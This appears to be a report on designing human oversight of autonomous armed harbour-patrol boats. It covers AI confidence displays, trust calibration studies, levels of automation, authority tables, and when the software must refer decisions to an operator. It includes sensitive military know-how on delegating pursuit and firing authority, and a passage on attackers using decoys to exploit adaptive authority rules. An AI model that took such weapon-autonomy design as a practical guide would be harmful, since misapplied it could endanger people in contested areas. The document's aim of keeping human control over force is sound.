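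The choice of format seems to matter less than designers might expect. *Displaying uncertainty* compared several formats and found few differences in performance, but people did better when the display showed uncertainty in finer steps. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) gave 600 online participants an AI prediction with its uncertainty. The display used either a needle on a scale or dots, and gave either a single estimate or a spread of estimates. Neither choice affected accuracy.

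Coarse verbal categories lose the benefit of finer steps. If "probably" covers 55 to 90 per cent, the operator can't see a contact's confidence figure fall from 88 to 68. A graded symbol on the map, with the number shown when the operator selects the contact, would avoid this.

### Trust, agreement and correct decisions

A study can report that a confidence display "worked" when it changed any of three things. Stated trust is how much trust in the system people report on a questionnaire. Agreement is how often they follow the system. Correctness is how often the final decision they make with its help is right.

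Suppose the harbour controller labels 100 contacts as threats or non-threats and gets 80 right. With only two labels, an operator who rejects a wrong label arrives at the right one. A navy tries the display with and without a confidence figure, and gets these invented results:

| | Without the figure | With the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust (out of 7) | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Right labels accepted (of 80) | 60 | 68 |
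| Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | 10 | 18 |
| All labels accepted (of 100) | 70 | 86 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 70 | 70 |

Trust and agreement both rise, but the operator makes the same number of correct decisions as before, because they accept eight more right labels and eight more wrong ones. The display with the confidence figure is worse if wrongly accepting a threat label can lead to shots at a fishing boat.

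### Pilots with an icing aid

The best evidence for confidence displays comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. A neural network helped the pilots detect and handle in-flight icing. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other 15 saw continual updates of its confidence. Each pilot flew 28 approaches.

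The pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The stall data make this result unusually persuasive because they measure what happened to the aircraft, not just how often pilots agreed with the aid.

However, the updated display both gave a figure for the case at hand and showed that figure changing, so the experiment can't show how much the trend adds to a single figure for each case. The pilots could also soon tell from the aircraft's behaviour when their response was failing. The harbour operator may get no such sign until Contact 17 is close to the pier.

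### Combat identification aids

Soldiers have a similar problem with devices meant to prevent them from shooting their own side. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a report for Canada's defence research agency, describes a device that sends a laser query from the rifle to a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet, which replies. A reply identifies a friend, but no reply may mean an enemy, a civilian, or a friend with a broken transponder. The soldier therefore needs to know how often no reply means an enemy.

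To measure whether people use that information properly, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands turned to signal detection theory, which separates two features of a person's decisions. Sensitivity is how well the person tells enemies from friends. Response bias is how much evidence the person demands before treating a target as an enemy. If correct decisions carry no cost, the best response bias is:

β = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of sparing an enemy)

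Here p is the probability that a silent target is an enemy. The soldier should shoot only if what they see is more than β times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend. If shooting a friend and failing to shoot an enemy are equally bad, β is 0.25 when p is 80 per cent and 0.67 when p is 60 per cent. If shooting a friend is ten times as bad, β rises to 2.5 and 6.7. People who show the same bias at both levels of reliability are not using the reliability figure, regardless of how much they say they trust the device.

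In the researchers' first experiment, published in 2009, participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability on their own. They trusted and relied on the aid more appropriately when they were told the true figure. Participants who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it. But belief in its reliability was not closely related to reliance, so a person could understand the figure without acting on it.

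Another experiment varied how the aid switched on and the form of its feedback. These changes affected participants' trust in the aid but generally not their reliance on it. Evaluators who used only a trust questionnaire would have concluded that the changes affected how people used the aid.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then compared ways of showing the reliability figure, in work published in full in 2011. According to Bryant, sensitivity increased when the display used a graphic that degraded as reliability fell. Reliance was more appropriate when a single element showed both the identification and its reliability than when separate elements did. On the harbour screen, that favours putting the confidence figure on Contact 17's symbol, because an operator in a hurry may see the label and miss a figure in a side panel.

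The preceding studies were simulations, but *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes live firing by 12 military police soldiers. They wore goggles that dimmed their vision and carried rifles with an identification aid that was correct either 100 or 60 per cent of the time. Both visibility and reliability significantly affected the soldiers' performance, but the study did not compare confidence displays.

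### Recent military experiments

Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) ran a virtual-reality experiment for the US Army, reported in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*. They tested 36 active-duty soldiers and analysed the results of 29. In each trial, a figure wearing friendly camouflage, enemy camouflage or a mixture walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away. A box always surrounded the figure. In some blocks of trials, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box also showed an estimate, from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy", that changed ten times a second.

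Neither display clearly changed the overall error rate, but both seemed to change which errors the soldiers made. For distant figures in unmixed camouflage, soldiers with only the box were careful about calling anyone an enemy, and were wrong in about 18 per cent of their "enemy" judgements and 38 per cent of their "friendly" ones. With the dots, the figures were 33 and 37 per cent, so the soldiers had largely lost that extra care. This matters because a wrong "enemy" judgement can lead a soldier to kill someone on their own side, though the estimates have wide margins of error.

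Gardony and colleagues interpret the change as greater trust in the display, which they infer from the soldiers' choices. The simulated estimate was designed to become more accurate as the figure approached, so it influenced the soldiers most when the figure was farthest away and the estimate was least reliable.

A system's testing record can also serve as a confidence display. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. After giving a first answer, cadets usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for these conditions or as still being tested and trained for them.

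Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as untested. Among 702 members of the public of similar age and education, the rates were almost equal, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response was sensible given what the cadets knew, but the researchers had set the correctness of the advice independently of the adviser's record, so the well-tested adviser was no more likely to be right and the description could not help the cadets make better decisions.

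The cadets resisted bad advice better than the public did. In the easier trials with AI advice, they switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Counting only trials in which the advice was wrong roughly doubles both rates.

The paper also classes 44 per cent of the cadets' trials as rejections of correct advice, but this figure probably overstates their distrust. It comes from 516 trials, roughly the total number of easy trials with AI advice that the design would have produced. It therefore seems to include trials where the advice matched the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change.

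*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian experiment with AI labels that carried no confidence figure. In the experiment, 81 trainee officers watched short films of a person approaching a patrol and decided whether to shoot or hold fire. The films had correct AI labels, incorrect labels or none. The picture was clear for 54 of the trainees and dark and blurred for the other 27.

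The labels had no significant effect on correct decisions in either group, although 27 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. Trainees nevertheless reported that, with the blurred films, correct labels had helped in 38 per cent of cases and incorrect labels had hurt in 45 per cent. Many said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest adding confidence values in future experiments, which would test whether a low value beside an incorrect label preserves trust in the correct ones.

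### Civilian studies

Marusich and colleagues, some of whom work for the US Army's research laboratory, ran an experiment in which 445 online participants made yes-or-no judgements from census, credit and school records, such as whether a student would pass. Participants received either no help, an AI prediction, or an AI prediction with a calibrated uncertainty display. After each decision, they learned whether they were right.

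Participants were most accurate with the uncertainty display. The gain over the prediction alone was small and only just statistically significant, but it did not come from taking longer to decide. Their confidence in their own answers also matched their accuracy better. The result shows that people can benefit from good uncertainty estimates, but the researchers had verified theirs against the true answers before showing them, which a navy can't do for a live contact.

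Other results are less favourable to confidence displays. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reviews earlier work that found no evidence that confidence scores made AI-assisted predictions more accurate. A separate confidence display also did not help in the Australian vehicle-selection experiment. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that low AI confidence reduced trust and agreement in a breast cancer task and made diagnosis take longer. Such caution is useful only if the system is wrong more often when its confidence is low.

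People may also fail to use an AI's track record. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37 per cent of questions correctly on their own and 50 per cent after seeing the AI's answer. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time, so they would probably have done much better by accepting every answer. Explanations then raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 49 per cent.

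A display can also change how sure people feel about their own judgement. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's while they worked with it, and that some of this effect remained when they later worked alone. If the commander phones to ask how sure the operator is about Contact 17, the operator's answer may partly reflect the confidence shown on the screen.

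### Why a calibrated figure may not help

An operator can improve on a calibrated figure only with evidence that the system has not already used. The 68 per cent probability that Contact 17 is suspicious corresponds to odds of about 2.1 to 1. If the harbour master reports a local angler in a similar boat, and such a report is ten times as likely when the contact is harmless as when it is suspicious, the odds are divided by ten to give 0.21 to 1, a probability of 18 per cent.

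If the operator has no such report, the correct figure is still 68 per cent, because the classifier has already taken the missing identification signal into account. The missing signal may still seem like further evidence. If it is four times as common among suspicious contacts, counting it again would multiply the odds by four and raise the probability to 89 per cent. Nobody on watch does this arithmetic, but an operator who looks at the same clues and feels surer is making the same mistake. The display can help by listing the evidence behind the figure.

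In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, participants had the same information as the AI. Only seven of the 148 who saw the uncertainty display were more accurate than the AI, compared with two of the 150 who saw its prediction alone. An operator with the same information as the AI can do little with a calibrated confidence figure except decide when to look for more evidence.

A threshold causes another problem, because it can turn the figure into an order. If standing instructions say to intercept every contact above 70 per cent, the operator will treat 69 and 71 as opposites, although they mean almost the same thing. The right threshold depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes:

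Act if p > cost of acting needlessly ÷ (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

If failing to pursue an attacker is nine times as bad as pursuing a harmless boat, the operator should order pursuit when the probability that the boat is an attacker exceeds 10 per cent. When only one boat is free to pursue, a needless pursuit may be three times as bad as before. The threshold then rises to 25 per cent, but a fixed line on the display would not show the change.

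Another icing experiment shows the danger of displaying a command. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches each. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display describing the icing, and nine had a command display recommending what to do. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice, but inaccurate information made them do worse than pilots with no aid, especially with the command display. Similarly, "Intercept" in red letters encourages an operator to obey without making the judgement that "Suspicious: 68%" would require, even if the same figure produced both.

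Operators may also stop reading a confidence figure that rarely changes. If the controller shows a calibrated 95 per cent beside every contact, the operator soon learns that checking it makes no difference, and may miss a 60 when it appears. Showing only low or falling figures would make them stand out, but an operator might then take a missing figure as a guarantee. The experiments with pilots and cadets were too short to measure this problem. The pilots in the updated-confidence study flew 28 approaches, and the cadets identified ten aircraft.

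### Training, expertise and time pressure

Even experts can benefit from confidence information, as McGuirl and Sarter's instructor pilots did. Evidence that military training improves its use is weaker. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, even after Kahn and colleagues allowed for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. But the public sample answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and came from nine countries. The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove training caused the difference.

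Feedback has better support. *As Confidence Aligns* found that the AI's confidence influenced people's own confidence less when they were told immediately whether they were right. When harbour instructors replay recorded contacts, they could also ask operators how confident they are before showing them the controller's figure. Operators would then see how often the controller is wrong when it shows 68, and whether they can tell which of those answers are wrong.

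The recent military studies provide little evidence about the effects of time pressure. Kahn and colleagues allowed ten seconds for the first identification in some trials and seven in others, but they also hid more of the aircraft in the harder trials. Gardony and colleagues used points and other game features to speed up decisions, and soldiers took 3.3 seconds on average, down from 15.7 in an earlier version. However, a programming error delayed the distant targets by about a second, so they could not analyse decision times. The Australian films lasted about 20 seconds, and some trainees felt no urgency. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suspect that people in more of a hurry would have relied more on the labels.

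A low confidence figure can slow the person reading it, as it did in the breast cancer study. The display should therefore pair the figure with a check that the operator has time to make, such as pointing another boat's camera at the contact.

Operators' expectations also affect their decisions. Bryant describes an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village. When their instructions warned of a general threat, they reported more hostile people and misidentified friends and neutrals as enemies slightly more often. An operator who has just read a warning about attack boats may therefore treat a displayed confidence of 68 per cent as near certainty. Instructors could test for this by replaying the same contacts with and without the warning and comparing the number of wrong acceptances.

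## Setting and showing the limits of the system's authority

An operator can read Contact 17's confidence figure correctly and still be wrong about what Boat 4 will do next. Boat 4's next action depends on the authority boundaries, which are the commander's limits on what the boats may do without a person's decision. The commander had time to think about these limits before the watch, but the operator has to know at 02:40 which ones apply.

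### Degrees of authority

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, ranked the ways in which a person and a computer can share a decision. Their scale has ten levels:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
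| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then carries it out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Level 5 is management by consent, the in-the-loop arrangement that applies to the harbour boats' guns. Level 6 is management by exception, the on-the-loop arrangement that applies to pursuit.

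Exception, which is meant to save effort, reduces the operator's button presses more than the attention required. Suppose the controller proposes 60 pursuits in a night and the operator would object to three. Under consent, the operator must answer 60 times. Under exception, the operator need answer only three times, but still has to look at all 60 proposals to find those three.

### Dividing authority by function

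Software may do one part of a job alone and need permission for the next, so a single level of automation can't describe the whole system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore gives a separate level to each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer using the model judges each proposed level by its effects on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and then considers the automation's reliability and the consequences of an error.

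In the harbour, the controller acquires and analyses information without needing approval, though the operator can change a label. It recommends which boat should respond, and its authority to act depends on what that response is.

The system's functions are less separate in practice than in theory. An operator who approves every shot has full authority over the action, but if the display shows only the word "suspicious", with no camera picture or radar track, the approval is only as reliable as that label. An operator approving an action therefore needs some access to the evidence that earlier functions used.

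*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of dividing authority between operator and software in displays for supervising a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. In one version, the software proposed tasks and the operator chose among them. In the other, the software generated tasks from the operator's goals and carried them out, and the operator could intervene only once they had begun. Two naval experts used both versions in a scenario that grew more urgent in three steps, and neither version was better throughout.

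The researchers then built a mixed version that gathers and interprets information by itself and ranks possible actions, giving reasons. It performs routine manoeuvres alone but refers safety-critical actions to the operator. Two more experts tried this version, and the evaluations supported using different levels for different functions. Four experts' opinions suggest that the design makes sense to people who know the work, but they can't show that it leads to better decisions.

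In the mode that van Tuijn and colleagues call "human-approved execution", the software acts after explicit approval *or* when a visible countdown runs out. They class the underlying level as human in the loop, but this is management by exception, because an operator who has left the desk would "approve" by not responding. Before accepting such a mode for a gun, a navy should test what happens when nobody responds, whatever the mode is called.

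Erik Theunissen and Brandon Suarez conclude that many tasks do not require high autonomy and that the best arrangements combine human and autonomous control. Their chapter appears in *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO collection edited by Williams and Scharre.

### Writing limits that software can enforce

Besides the levels that set who decides, other limits restrict where, when and how much the system may do. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that commanders need these limits because events in the surroundings trigger an autonomous weapon, so the person who switches it on does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. Limits narrow the range of possible results. The study lists restrictions on targets, tasks,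 duration, area and effects, along with ways to deactivate the weapon and make it fail safely.

For the harbour boats, the commander's wishes might become these rules:

| Kind of limit | The commander's wish | The rule in software |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Stay in the patrol area | Reject any route that crosses a line drawn through listed coordinates |
| Time | Pursue only at night | Allow pursuit from 22:00 to 06:00, then cancel the permission |
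| Target or task | Follow suspicious boats only | Allow pursuit only of contacts labelled "suspicious" |
| Number of actions | Don't empty the harbour | Allow two pursuits at once across the fleet |
| Required certainty | Be reasonably sure | Require a calibrated probability of at least 60 per cent, in tested conditions |
| Withdrawal | Come home if something breaks | Lock the gun and return after five minutes without a link, or below 20 per cent fuel |

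Each rule needs more thought than its wording suggests. A boat at 30 knots covers about 15 metres a second. If it takes six seconds to turn away and its position is accurate to within 10 metres, the software must start the turn about 100 metres before the edge of the patrol area. The gun needs a separate boundary, because a boat well inside the patrol area can fire a round that lands far outside it.

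A time limit is easy to enforce, since each boat carries a clock and can cancel an expired permission even when it has lost contact with the shore. The limit on targets is much weaker because the software can check only the label the classifier assigns. If the classifier labels a fishing boat suspicious, the rule permits the pursuit. A limit on tasks doesn't have this weakness, since engineers can disconnect the gun's firing circuit on boats sent only to observe, so that a wrong label can't make the gun fire.

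Pursuits become difficult to count when several boats share one allowance. With Boat 2 following Contact 12 and Boat 4 heading for Contact 17, the controller has used both of its allowed pursuits and needs consent for a third. But a boat that has lost its link cannot receive the current count, so the rule must also bar it from starting a pursuit.

The certainty rule must name the event whose probability it uses and the conditions in which engineers tested the calibration.

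Withdrawal rules also help the operator predict what a boat will do when it loses its link. Boat 6 lost its link at 02:38 and will turn for home at 02:43, because its rule is to turn back after five minutes without a link. If the display shows the rule and the turn time, the operator can plan around the withdrawal without contact with the boat.

These checks are best kept in a small program that sits between the controller and the boat's motors and gun and blocks any command that breaks a rule. Engineers can test a short list of rules far more thoroughly than a neural network. The British defence company QinetiQ used a similar arrangement in a trial of its Banshee drone alongside a crewed jet. Unmanned Systems Technology's *UK's First Manned-Unmanned Teaming Demonstration with Jet Aircraft* (2024) reports that built-in safety systems could override the drone's autonomy to keep it inside a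 safe operating area.

Sometimes it is easier to change the surroundings than the software. Boulanin and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of control and give the example of keeping civilians out of the area during an operation. If the harbour master closes the ferry lane from midnight to five, the autonomous boats have to recognise one fewer kind of vessel during those hours.

### Words that resist translation

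Some vague words become usable once somebody picks a number. "Near the pier" can mean within 300 metres, and "fast" can mean above 15 knots. People may dispute the numbers, but the software can measure distance and speed.

No sensor measures "hostile intent", because the term refers to what someone plans to do. Engineers can substitute observable signs, such as a boat coming within 300 metres of the pier at more than 15 knots and ignoring two hails. But that test would flag an angler with a dead radio and a stuck throttle, and miss an attacker who approaches at six knots and answers the hails. Adding conditions changes which people the rule misjudges, but the rule still doesn't measure intent.

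The same difficulty affects "necessary" and "proportionate", which require someone to weigh one harm against another. For such words, the software can require a person to decide, and it can collect the facts that person will want. The display should then show those facts, such as "280 metres from pier, 20 knots, no reply to two hails." If it shows "hostile intent detected" instead, the operator may approve a shot believing that someone has already made the legal judgement.

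### PACT: authority as a contract

Britain's Ministry of Defence developed one of the most detailed schemes for delegating authority in its Cognitive Cockpit project, which aimed to help pilots of single-seat fighters when they were overloaded. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a paper by Taylor, Brown and Dickson for a 2002 NATO symposium, describes the scheme, called PACT (pilot authorisation and control of tasks). For each task, such as jamming a radar or planning a new route, the pilot makes a "contract" with the computer that sets how much authority the computer has.

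PACT has six levels. At level 0 the pilot does everything. At level 1 the computer advises only on request, and at level 2 it offers advice without being asked. At level 3 it acts on its advice if the pilot authorises it, which is called management by consent. At level 4 it acts unless the pilot revokes the action, which is called management by exception. At level 5 it acts automatically and the pilot can only interrupt. The designers named the middle levels after army terms for one unit supporting another, such as "at call" and "direct support", so that the names would be familiar to military users.

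A pilot can keep a personal set of defaults, choose levels while planning the flight, or change them in the air by voice, touch screen or buttons on the throttle and stick. The computer can also change a level by itself, but only under rules the pilot agreed to beforehand.

The prototype's control station displayed such a contract by showing both the authority in force and what it might become. For example, the default for releasing chaff, the metallic strips that confuse an enemy's radar, was level 5. Beside the default, the screen showed the levels to which the task could move and, in reversed contrast, those that were unavailable. If less than 30 per cent of the chaff remained, the task could drop to level 4, 2 or 0, but not to 3 or 1. The user could look up the rule behind the change.

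Taylor and colleagues report that the project demonstrated the approach in a scenario where a pilot with a heavy workload faced a sudden threat. They worked through its use for disoriented pilots on a storyboard. They give no figures comparing errors or reaction times with and without PACT, so the paper is good evidence that engineers can build such contracts but doesn't show that pilots fly better with them.

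A British flight trial in 2007 tested a similar division of authority, though not PACT itself. One pilot in a Tornado fighter managed a converted airliner standing in for a drone and three simulated aircraft. Flight International's *RAF fighter pilot controls four strike aircraft in trial* reports that the pilot sent the group to search an area for moving ground targets. The aircraft organised themselves and sent back pictures. The pilot then ranked the targets and authorised the simulated bombing. In PACT's terms, the search was close to level 5 and the strike was at level 3.

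The test pilot, Squadron Leader Andy Blythe, took control of the drones midway through the flight. The technical leader told The Engineer in *Flight plan* that the effect on the pilot's workload was one of the main questions. Blythe said that managing the group was "no more difficult a demand than operating a sensor like a targeting pod". His remark is encouraging, but it isn't a measurement, and a test pilot on a planned flight is unusually well prepared. Britain has since returned to the idea, and Janes reports that BAE Systems and QinetiQ have tested control of drones from a Typhoon fighter in simulation, with live trials expected in 2026.

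### Playbooks and working agreements

PACT sets authority task by task, while a playbook, a collection of plays like those in IMPACT, lets the operator delegate a group of tasks by name. The operator names the play and adds as much detail as the situation allows: a goal, part of a plan, things to avoid, things that must happen, or priorities. "Screen the north entrance with two boats, keep out of the ferry lane, and save fuel if you can" contains all of these except a partial plan.

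The method works only if the operator and the software break the task down in the same way. If the "screen" play includes hailing every vessel, an operator who expected it only to watch silently has authorised the hailing by accident. A play for intercepting a boat should therefore list the actions it includes and the level of authority for each. If the system must request permission to fire, calling the play shouldn't grant that permission.

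*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments that tested playbooks in a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. They used plays, steered the robots from point to point by hand, or did both. The flexible interface improved performance. This supports keeping manual control available beside the plays, as the harbour does with Boat 3, although an operator who takes manual control may forget to hand the boat back.

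Plays also work well when they are written for a game with fixed rules. Playbooks have helped most clearly in situations that their designers foresaw. When a situation doesn't quite match any play, an operator may call the closest one because it is available, and may have lost the habit of building a plan from smaller pieces.

A working agreement covers the people as well as the software. Before the mission, the team writes down who does each task, which events transfer it to another party, and when a person may override the software. For the harbour, the team would also specify who answers requests while the operator is away from the desk, which no controller setting can determine. None of the trials described here isolates the effect of writing such an agreement, so the argument for one rests mainly on the confusion it should prevent.

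### The harbour's authority table

The commander's agreement for the watch could fit on one page:

| Action | Authority | If the operator does nothing | Who may widen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, avoid collisions | Automatic | Continues | Not applicable |
| Hail, use searchlight | Automatic | Continues | Not applicable |
| Follow or intercept a suspicious contact | By exception, two at once | Goes ahead | Commander |
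| Come within 50 metres to block a contact | By consent | Does not happen | Commander |
| Fire the machine gun | By consent, each burst | Does not happen | Nobody during the watch |
| Leave the patrol area, or fire towards the ferry lane or fuel pier | Forbidden | Does not happen | Nobody during the watch |

The third column matters most under pressure, because it gives the result of silence without making the operator remember what "by exception" means.

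Showing this table for all six boats would fill the screen, so the display can show it only for the boat the operator selects. At 02:41, the table for Boat 4 might have three lines: "May do now: follow, hail. Needs your consent: block, fire. Forbidden: fire towards ferry lane." Words and distinct shapes should mark the three groups, because colours alone are hard to tell apart in poor light or for a colour-blind operator, and red may already mean low fuel. A fleet-wide line would show "Pursuits: 2 of 2 in use", because no single boat's table shows that the shared allowance has run out.

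The map can show the patrol boundary faintly until a boat is about to reach it, then brighten the line and display the time left. A forbidden action should remain visible, with the reason it is forbidden, because the operator may waste seconds looking for a button that has disappeared.

### Changing authority during the watch

At 01:15, well before Contact 17 appears, the harbour master phones to say that thirty fishing boats will cross the patrol area between 01:30 and 02:15. They are leaving early to get ahead of bad weather, and several have no working identification signal. Under the current table, the controller could label some of them suspicious and start chasing them.

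The operator decides to move pursuit from exception to consent until 02:15. The commander's agreement lets the operator tighten any limit at once and later return to the original table, but only the commander can widen limits beyond it. The agreement is stricter about widening because a mistake there may let a boat do something that nobody can undo. Tightening a limit by mistake may lose a pursuit, which can be serious, but the operator can reverse the change in seconds.

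Before the operator confirms the new rule, the display lists what will change. The rule covers only pursuits that have not started, and Boat 2 is already following a contact, so the software must prompt the operator to choose whether Boat 2 continues or breaks off. The operator lets it continue and confirms the change at 01:17.

The shore computer sends all six boats Table 8, which replaces Table 7. Five acknowledge it within two seconds. Boat 3 doesn't reply, so the computer sends the table again and the display keeps that boat marked "Table 7: may pursue without consent". It would be dangerous to show the new authority on all six boats just because the operator had pressed the button. The display changes Boat 3's mark only when the boat acknowledges the new table, at 01:18.

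The operator acted within the agreement, so the sleeping commander receives a notice to read on waking. The log records who made the change, when and why, and which table each boat was using. If another operator took over at 02:00, the handover screen would show the temporary rule first, because that operator would otherwise expect the usual one.

At 02:15 the display prompts the operator to decide whether to restore the original table. The table does not revert automatically, because the fishing boats may be late and a busy operator might not notice that the system's six boats were again authorized to start pursuits. After the last fishing boat clears the harbour at 02:20, the operator restores the table and all six boats confirm it. Boat 4 can then head for Contact 17 at 02:40 without waiting for approval.

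### Fixed and adaptive boundaries

The harbour's boundaries were adjustable that night, but only a person moved them. An adaptive boundary moves when the software detects a condition, such as too many requests waiting for one operator, so it can relieve an operator who has no time to ask for help. In the Cognitive Cockpit project, the extreme case was a pilot who blacks out or loses all sense of which way is up. Taylor and colleagues cite US Air Force data in which such disorientation accounted for a fifth of the service's most serious accidents between 1991 and 2000, and for 60 deaths.

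Pilots only guardedly accepted the idea of a computer taking control, and the need to override the pilot "proved hard to sell". Taylor and colleagues think it is probably always better to help a pilot who can still fly than to replace them, even briefly. Their reasons include that automation can be unpredictable and that pilots can lose track of its mode, be slow to regain control and lose skill.

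It is also hardest to detect that someone needs help when the need is greatest. The project's monitoring software estimated the pilot's state from brain activity, heart rate, eye movements and use of the controls. Taylor and colleagues expect clear signs from a pilot who knows that something is wrong and is struggling. But a pilot who is disoriented without knowing it, which they call the most dangerous kind of disorientation, would look relaxed and normal. The aircraft's movements are then better evidence. An operator who has overlooked the empty north entrance would probably look calm too, so the harbour software should check for the gap and for unanswered requests before it checks the operator's pulse.

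An adaptive rule can change who holds a task just when the operator is too busy to notice. Van Tuijn and colleagues list the resulting confusion about who is in control as a drawback of their own mixed design. Setting the thresholds for taking and returning control too close together makes it worse. If the software takes over camera pointing whenever five requests are waiting and gives it back at four, control may switch every few seconds. Engineers can prevent this by widening the gap, for example by having the software take over at five and return control only after the number has stayed below two for several minutes.

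An opponent may also exploit the rule. If heavy workload allowed the boats to block vessels without the operator's consent, an attacker could send a dozen decoys and choose when the operator lost the decision. This is a strong reason not to apply adaptive rules to the use of force. Van Tuijn and colleagues let planners "hard-lock" a critical task so that nobody can switch it to autonomous execution during the mission, and control of the gun should be locked in this way.

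For less dangerous tasks, the software can propose a change of authority and wait for the operator to accept it. This takes a moment of attention, but the operator then knows whether the software has the task. Fully automatic changes are easiest to justify for work such as pointing cameras, where a mistake does little harm and the operator can take the task back with one press. A change that only restricts the boats, such as requiring consent for pursuit when fog sets in, is safer than one that gives them more freedom, but it sends the operator more requests when requests are hardest to judge.

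## When the system must refer a decision to a person

At 02:42 Boat 4 crosses Contact 17's path and hails it, and nobody answers. The next step is to block the contact at close range, which needs the operator's consent, so the controller has to stop and ask. Reaching the limit of its authority is one kind of escalation trigger. Others come from doubt about the facts, or from a plan that the software is allowed to carry out but the commander would not want.

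### What sets off a request

| Trigger | Example in the harbour | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | A contact has a 28 per cent chance of being a threat | Whether the figure lies between two set limits |
| Unfamiliar input | Fog is thicker than in any test | Whether the image or conditions fall outside the tested range |
| Conflicting sensors | The camera label is "fishing boat", but radar shows 35 knots | Whether both readings can be true |
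| Authority boundary | Boat 4 is about to block a contact | The authority table |
| High stakes | An unidentified vessel is heading for the fuel pier | The worst likely result, whatever the label |
| Degraded link | Boat 6's signal is fading | Signal strength and the age of the last report |
| Plan against intent | The plan leaves the north entrance empty for six minutes | The commander's written goals |

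Low confidence, unfamiliar input and conflicting sensors all indicate doubt about what the contact is, and the operator needs new evidence to resolve it. When the system reaches the limit of its authority, the facts may be clear, but the operator still has to decide because the commander reserved that decision for a person.

A link trigger has to work early because Boat 6 can't send a request once its link has failed. Its software should send one while the signal is weakening, and the shore computer should raise its own request when reports stop arriving. Software can check a plan against the commander's intent, such as "keep both entrances covered", only if the commander wrote that intent down.

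One contact may set off several triggers within seconds. The software should merge them into a single request so that the operator doesn't have to answer several questions about the same contact.

### What the request must contain

"Contact 17: proceed?" is a poor request. The operator can't tell what would proceed, why the question has come up now or what silence will do. A better one, at 02:42:20, would read:

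- **Decision:** May Boat 4 block Contact 17, coming within 50 metres? Answer by 02:43:00.
- **Why you:** Blocking needs your consent.
- **Evidence:** 20 knots towards the fuel pier, 1,300 metres away. No identification signal. No reply to one hail.
- **Not known:** Who is aboard. Spray blocks the camera.
- **Other choices:** Keep following, or hail again (15 seconds).
- **If you don't answer:** Boat 4 keeps following and does not block.

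The operator learns from the reason for the request what kind of help the controller needs. If conflicting sensors had triggered the request, the reason would include both readings, and the operator would start by finding out which one was wrong. The list of other choices matters because a yes-or-no question would hide the option of getting more evidence first. Researchers have mostly tested such display elements one at a time, so a navy would still need to test the whole request with its own operators.

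### When a question is worth its cost

The software needs a rule for how doubtful a contact must be before it asks the operator. Suppose dismissing a real threat carries a penalty of 100, a false alarm that turns out the harbour guard carries a penalty of 10, and a question carries a penalty of 2 because it takes the operator's time and attention. The commander has to choose these numbers, because they express how bad each result is compared with the others.

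Let p be the calibrated probability that the contact is a threat, and assume for now that the operator always answers correctly. The expected costs are:

- Dismiss: 100 × p
- Raise the alarm: 10 × (1 − p)
- Ask: 2

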